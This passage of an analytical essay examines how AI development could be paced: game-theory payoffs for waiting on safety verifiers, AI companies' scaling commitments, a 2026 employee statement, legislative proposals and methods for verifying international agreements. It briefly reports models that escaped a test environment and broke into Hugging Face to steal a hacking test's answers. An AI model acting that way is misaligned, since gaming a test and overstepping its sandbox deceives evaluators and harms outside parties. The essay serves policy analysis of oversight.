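Dalrymple's reply therefore works only if the proofs take longer than the specification, as they may for a firewall. AI help with drafting specifications would reduce this problem, but least for the specifications people disagree about.

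The claim of a win on both sides also fits poorly with Dalrymple's reason for cancelling ARIA's machine-learning phase: companies would develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. If they would do so without ARIA's tools, training on the tools adds little benefit and little danger. If the tools make a large difference, they could shorten the time left for everything else. Dalrymple could answer that the tools mainly change *which* abilities improve, favouring the ability to write software that comes with a proof. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how far skill at formal proof carries over to more dangerous work, such as finding ways to break into computers.

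Training on the tools also gives a model a lot of practice against a proof-checking kernel that may later have to screen its outputs. Developers can fairly easily use a different kernel for the final check, now that Lean has several, but they don't have alternative specifications of harm to switch to in the same way.

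## Whether developers can be held to the order

A verifier affects only the developers who wait for its result, and those who wait can lose customers, staff and investors if a rival goes ahead. Suppose developers A and B can each build a dangerous system now or wait until a good verifier is ready. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
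| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to wait for a safety verifier or go ahead without one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both wait and 1 if both go ahead, so both would rather wait together. But A does better by going ahead whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. The same is true for B, so both go ahead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading American AI companies.

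The result can change if each developer can see whether the other has waited and still has time to react. Suppose they agree that each will wait only as long as the other does. If A secretly starts building, there is a chance *d* that B notices in time and goes ahead too, which leaves both with 1. A's average payoff from cheating is then

4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*

and this is less than the 3 from waiting if *d* is above one-third. A bigger prize calls for better detection. If going ahead alone were worth 10, *d* would have to be above 78%.

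The real payoffs may be more favorable to waiting. An unsafe system could harm the company that built it, so going ahead alone might be worth only 2. A would then prefer to wait whenever it thought B was more likely than not to wait. The remaining problem would be trust, which gets harder with more rivals. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is only 59%.

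Slowing down may also cost less than companies fear. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November 2026 when it announced its six-week training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is weak evidence, since many things move a share price and the company had gone public only 11 days earlier.

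### Promises with a trigger

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, work will continue only once stated safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get such help from it.

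This promise sets an order of development without forecasting dates, because a capability triggers it. But it requires two verifiers, one to recognise the capability and another to judge the safeguards. If the first misses the capability, the promise never takes effect.

Anthropic adopted the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Because the promise covered training, the safeguards had to come before the system itself, not just before its release. The promise was never quite absolute, and by 2024 Anthropic had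 reserved the option of lowering its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now promises to publish regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly". Anthropic commits to "pursue the relevant goals" in the roadmap once its models can automate AI research.

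The new wording sets goals, which a company can pursue while it trains the next model, so it no longer fixes an order. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Outsiders can easily confirm that a project has started, but that doesn't show that the safeguards work.

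Anthropic (2026) called the revision an effort to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had reached a threshold. Kaplan gave TIME a blunter reason, that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. That is the outcome in the table where A waits alone and gets 0.

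Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger could rise slowly and never reach a point that sets off an alarm. A promise that depends on what competitors do can work, as the payoffs show, but here the company that wants to continue also judges whether its rivals have left it a choice. A rival that watched Anthropic loosen one promise as it became harder to keep also has less reason to rely on the next.

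OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached its "critical" level of risk, until it could build better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Several outside experts thought this might have crossed the threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed it by the end of the month, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model involved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused some training. Nobody outside the company could tell whether these steps fulfilled its pledge.

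### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its only request is that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The statement first had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A day later it had 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

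Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, Kaplan and Leike at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Gao and Schulman, who had measured the effects of training models against a faulty reward model, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. But by one rough count, which Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, so the statement is better evidence of research leaders' views than of their workforces' views.

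Three disclosures preceded the statement. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

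The models were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability, and they attacked the verifier by breaking into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

The signatories want the option to slow AI development if AI starts to improve itself faster than people can understand or control, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. This applies the verifier-first argument to governance by asking people to prepare the means to slow down before they need it, because negotiating an agreement and developing the technology to enforce it may take longer than the warning they get. Dean Ball, a signatory who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, called it negligent to have no plan for how to slow down.

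The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the statement by writing that the companies "could just stop". The signatories answer that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, since one that stops alone may only lose its place to a rival. Soares criticized the statement's wording as far too mild for a danger that many experts consider existential, and doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, the ability to slow or stop development is useful only if people are willing to keep using it for a very long time.

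### From brakes to speed limits

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked AI companies to slow down. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification, and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. It is unclear how anyone would demonstrate this without an agreed way to measure safety.

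The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also called for slower progress. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He favored both delaying the dangerous system and developing checks alongside existing systems.

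Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the first step alone, which lets its rivals see whether it is keeping its promises but gives it no information about the rivals.

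At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

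Amodei's proposals for legislation also became stricter. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airliners and proposed that outside testers examine the largest ones for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), with the government able to block their release. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said the government should also be able to block training and use inside the company, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. This would move the check from before release to before building, as in the original Responsible Scaling Policy, but with the force of law.

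*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Congress had passed no such law by early December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

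The most specific new proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the pressure to keep pace with competitors.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. With a 60-to-90-day wait after every improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later. Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay it by about two weeks if the company followed the rule throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. These are median results from a forecasting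 model with wide uncertainty, but even much longer delays would fall far short of a year or two.

Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, which is sensible because a way to slow development can be validated only by using it. He disagrees with Amodei about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can enforce a cap without judging whether a model is safe, which helps while verifiers are unreliable. But a cap restricts harmless and dangerous work alike, as the weakened bacterium of the 1970s did.

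Controlling the pace of AI development requires measuring it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents evidence from the company's own research on how much AI was speeding up AI development. The share of code that Claude writes is easy to count but a poor measure of speed, because some code matters far more than the rest. METR produced a better measure in November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that speed, the company would have to stop for six months of every year to return to its earlier annual rate of progress.

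### Checking on another country

Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, American companies that slowed down alone could lose their whole lead before gaining the year or two he wanted. He hopes to lengthen the lead with export controls on chips. Lifland's group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. The group would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show that the offer was serious, and resume it slowly only if talks failed. So far the two governments have taken the much smaller step of setting up a hotline for reporting incidents.

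An agreement would need the second kind of verification that Trager described, in which one party checks on another that may be cheating. Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten methods in a 2024 paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Governments can already use several of them, including satellite imagery, electricity monitoring, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers. These methods need little or no cooperation from the other country, but they reveal more about the size of a data centre than about what its chips are doing. From above, a data centre used to train a forbidden model can look the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

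Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies would show more. Inspectors have long done similar work at nuclear sites, but a country has to let them in and may fear they will learn its secrets.

The least mature methods use the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit described one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the neural network it is training.
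2. The developer keeps an account of every large training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and check that their records match the account, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

Random sampling would let inspectors check relatively few chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips and left a record on each, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. But the method fails if the country can hide chips or alter the records, and someone would have to make the recording system secure against a government that physically holds the hardware.

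Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), concluded that states could "eventually" check one another by six largely independent routes. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Most of the hardware still had to be built or tested against determined attackers. The routes that rely on people could start soonest. Attached devices could be added to existing data centres, but built-in features require manufacturers to design new chips and data centres to replace old ones, which takes years.

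A limit on computing power is easier to verify than an order of development. To show that it had waited for a verifier, a country would have to prove that its system had passed the verifier's checks, that the system it tested was the one it was running, and that it had no other system. It would probably want to do this without revealing the system.

### The case against enforcing an order

The usual objection is that rivals will not comply. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked what reason China would have to hold back if American companies slowed down. Early in 2026 Amodei himself had argued that authoritarian countries would keep going, since AI was so valuable and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. On this view a rule makes things worse, because it holds back the developers who obey it, who are probably the more careful ones, so the first dangerous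 system comes from someone less careful.

This is a strong argument against a long delay by one country. It is weaker against a short delay by a leader, or against building the means of verification now, which would waste little if nobody used them. It also depends on rivals wanting to race whatever others do. If China's leaders also fear losing control of AI, the payoffs may be closer to those in the version where trust is the only obstacle.

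The AI researcher Nora Belrose objected in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a much larger leap once it ended. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year. After a three-year freeze, the next model could use eight times as much as the last. Without the freeze, researchers would have had a year to study a model at each doubling. The objection is therefore most serious for people who want checks to develop alongside the systems.

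A regulator could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. Three doublings at four-month intervals would spread the increase over a year. But the regulator would have to keep control during that year, when every developer could see how much it stood to gain by breaking the rule. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models, which would make the jump smaller.

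The remaining objection is that whoever certifies the verifier decides who may build the most valuable technology in the world, and could pass friends and fail enemies. Amodei accepts this danger, and would limit the government's power to four named risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. There is already some cause for concern, because in the two months before *Pacing the Frontier*, the Trump administration restricted some models and released others "with few rules or transparency", as Nolan puts it. Two Anthropic models were unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These events show that a government can make leading developers wait, but not that it will do so for good reasons.

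Established companies could also benefit from strict rules, because they can afford tests that a small competitor cannot. The Next Web notes that critics raise this suspicion about every safety letter from large AI companies, and calls it "a charge, not a proven motive". The suspicion is relevant here because Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

One way to spread the power, which Amodei also suggests, is to license several private evaluators instead of a single agency. But developers could then choose the most lenient evaluator, or go to another after failing, which would have the same effect as resubmitting a system until it passes. Proof certificates, where possible, would leave the certifier little room to cheat on the verdict, and most of the power would pass to whoever writes the specification.
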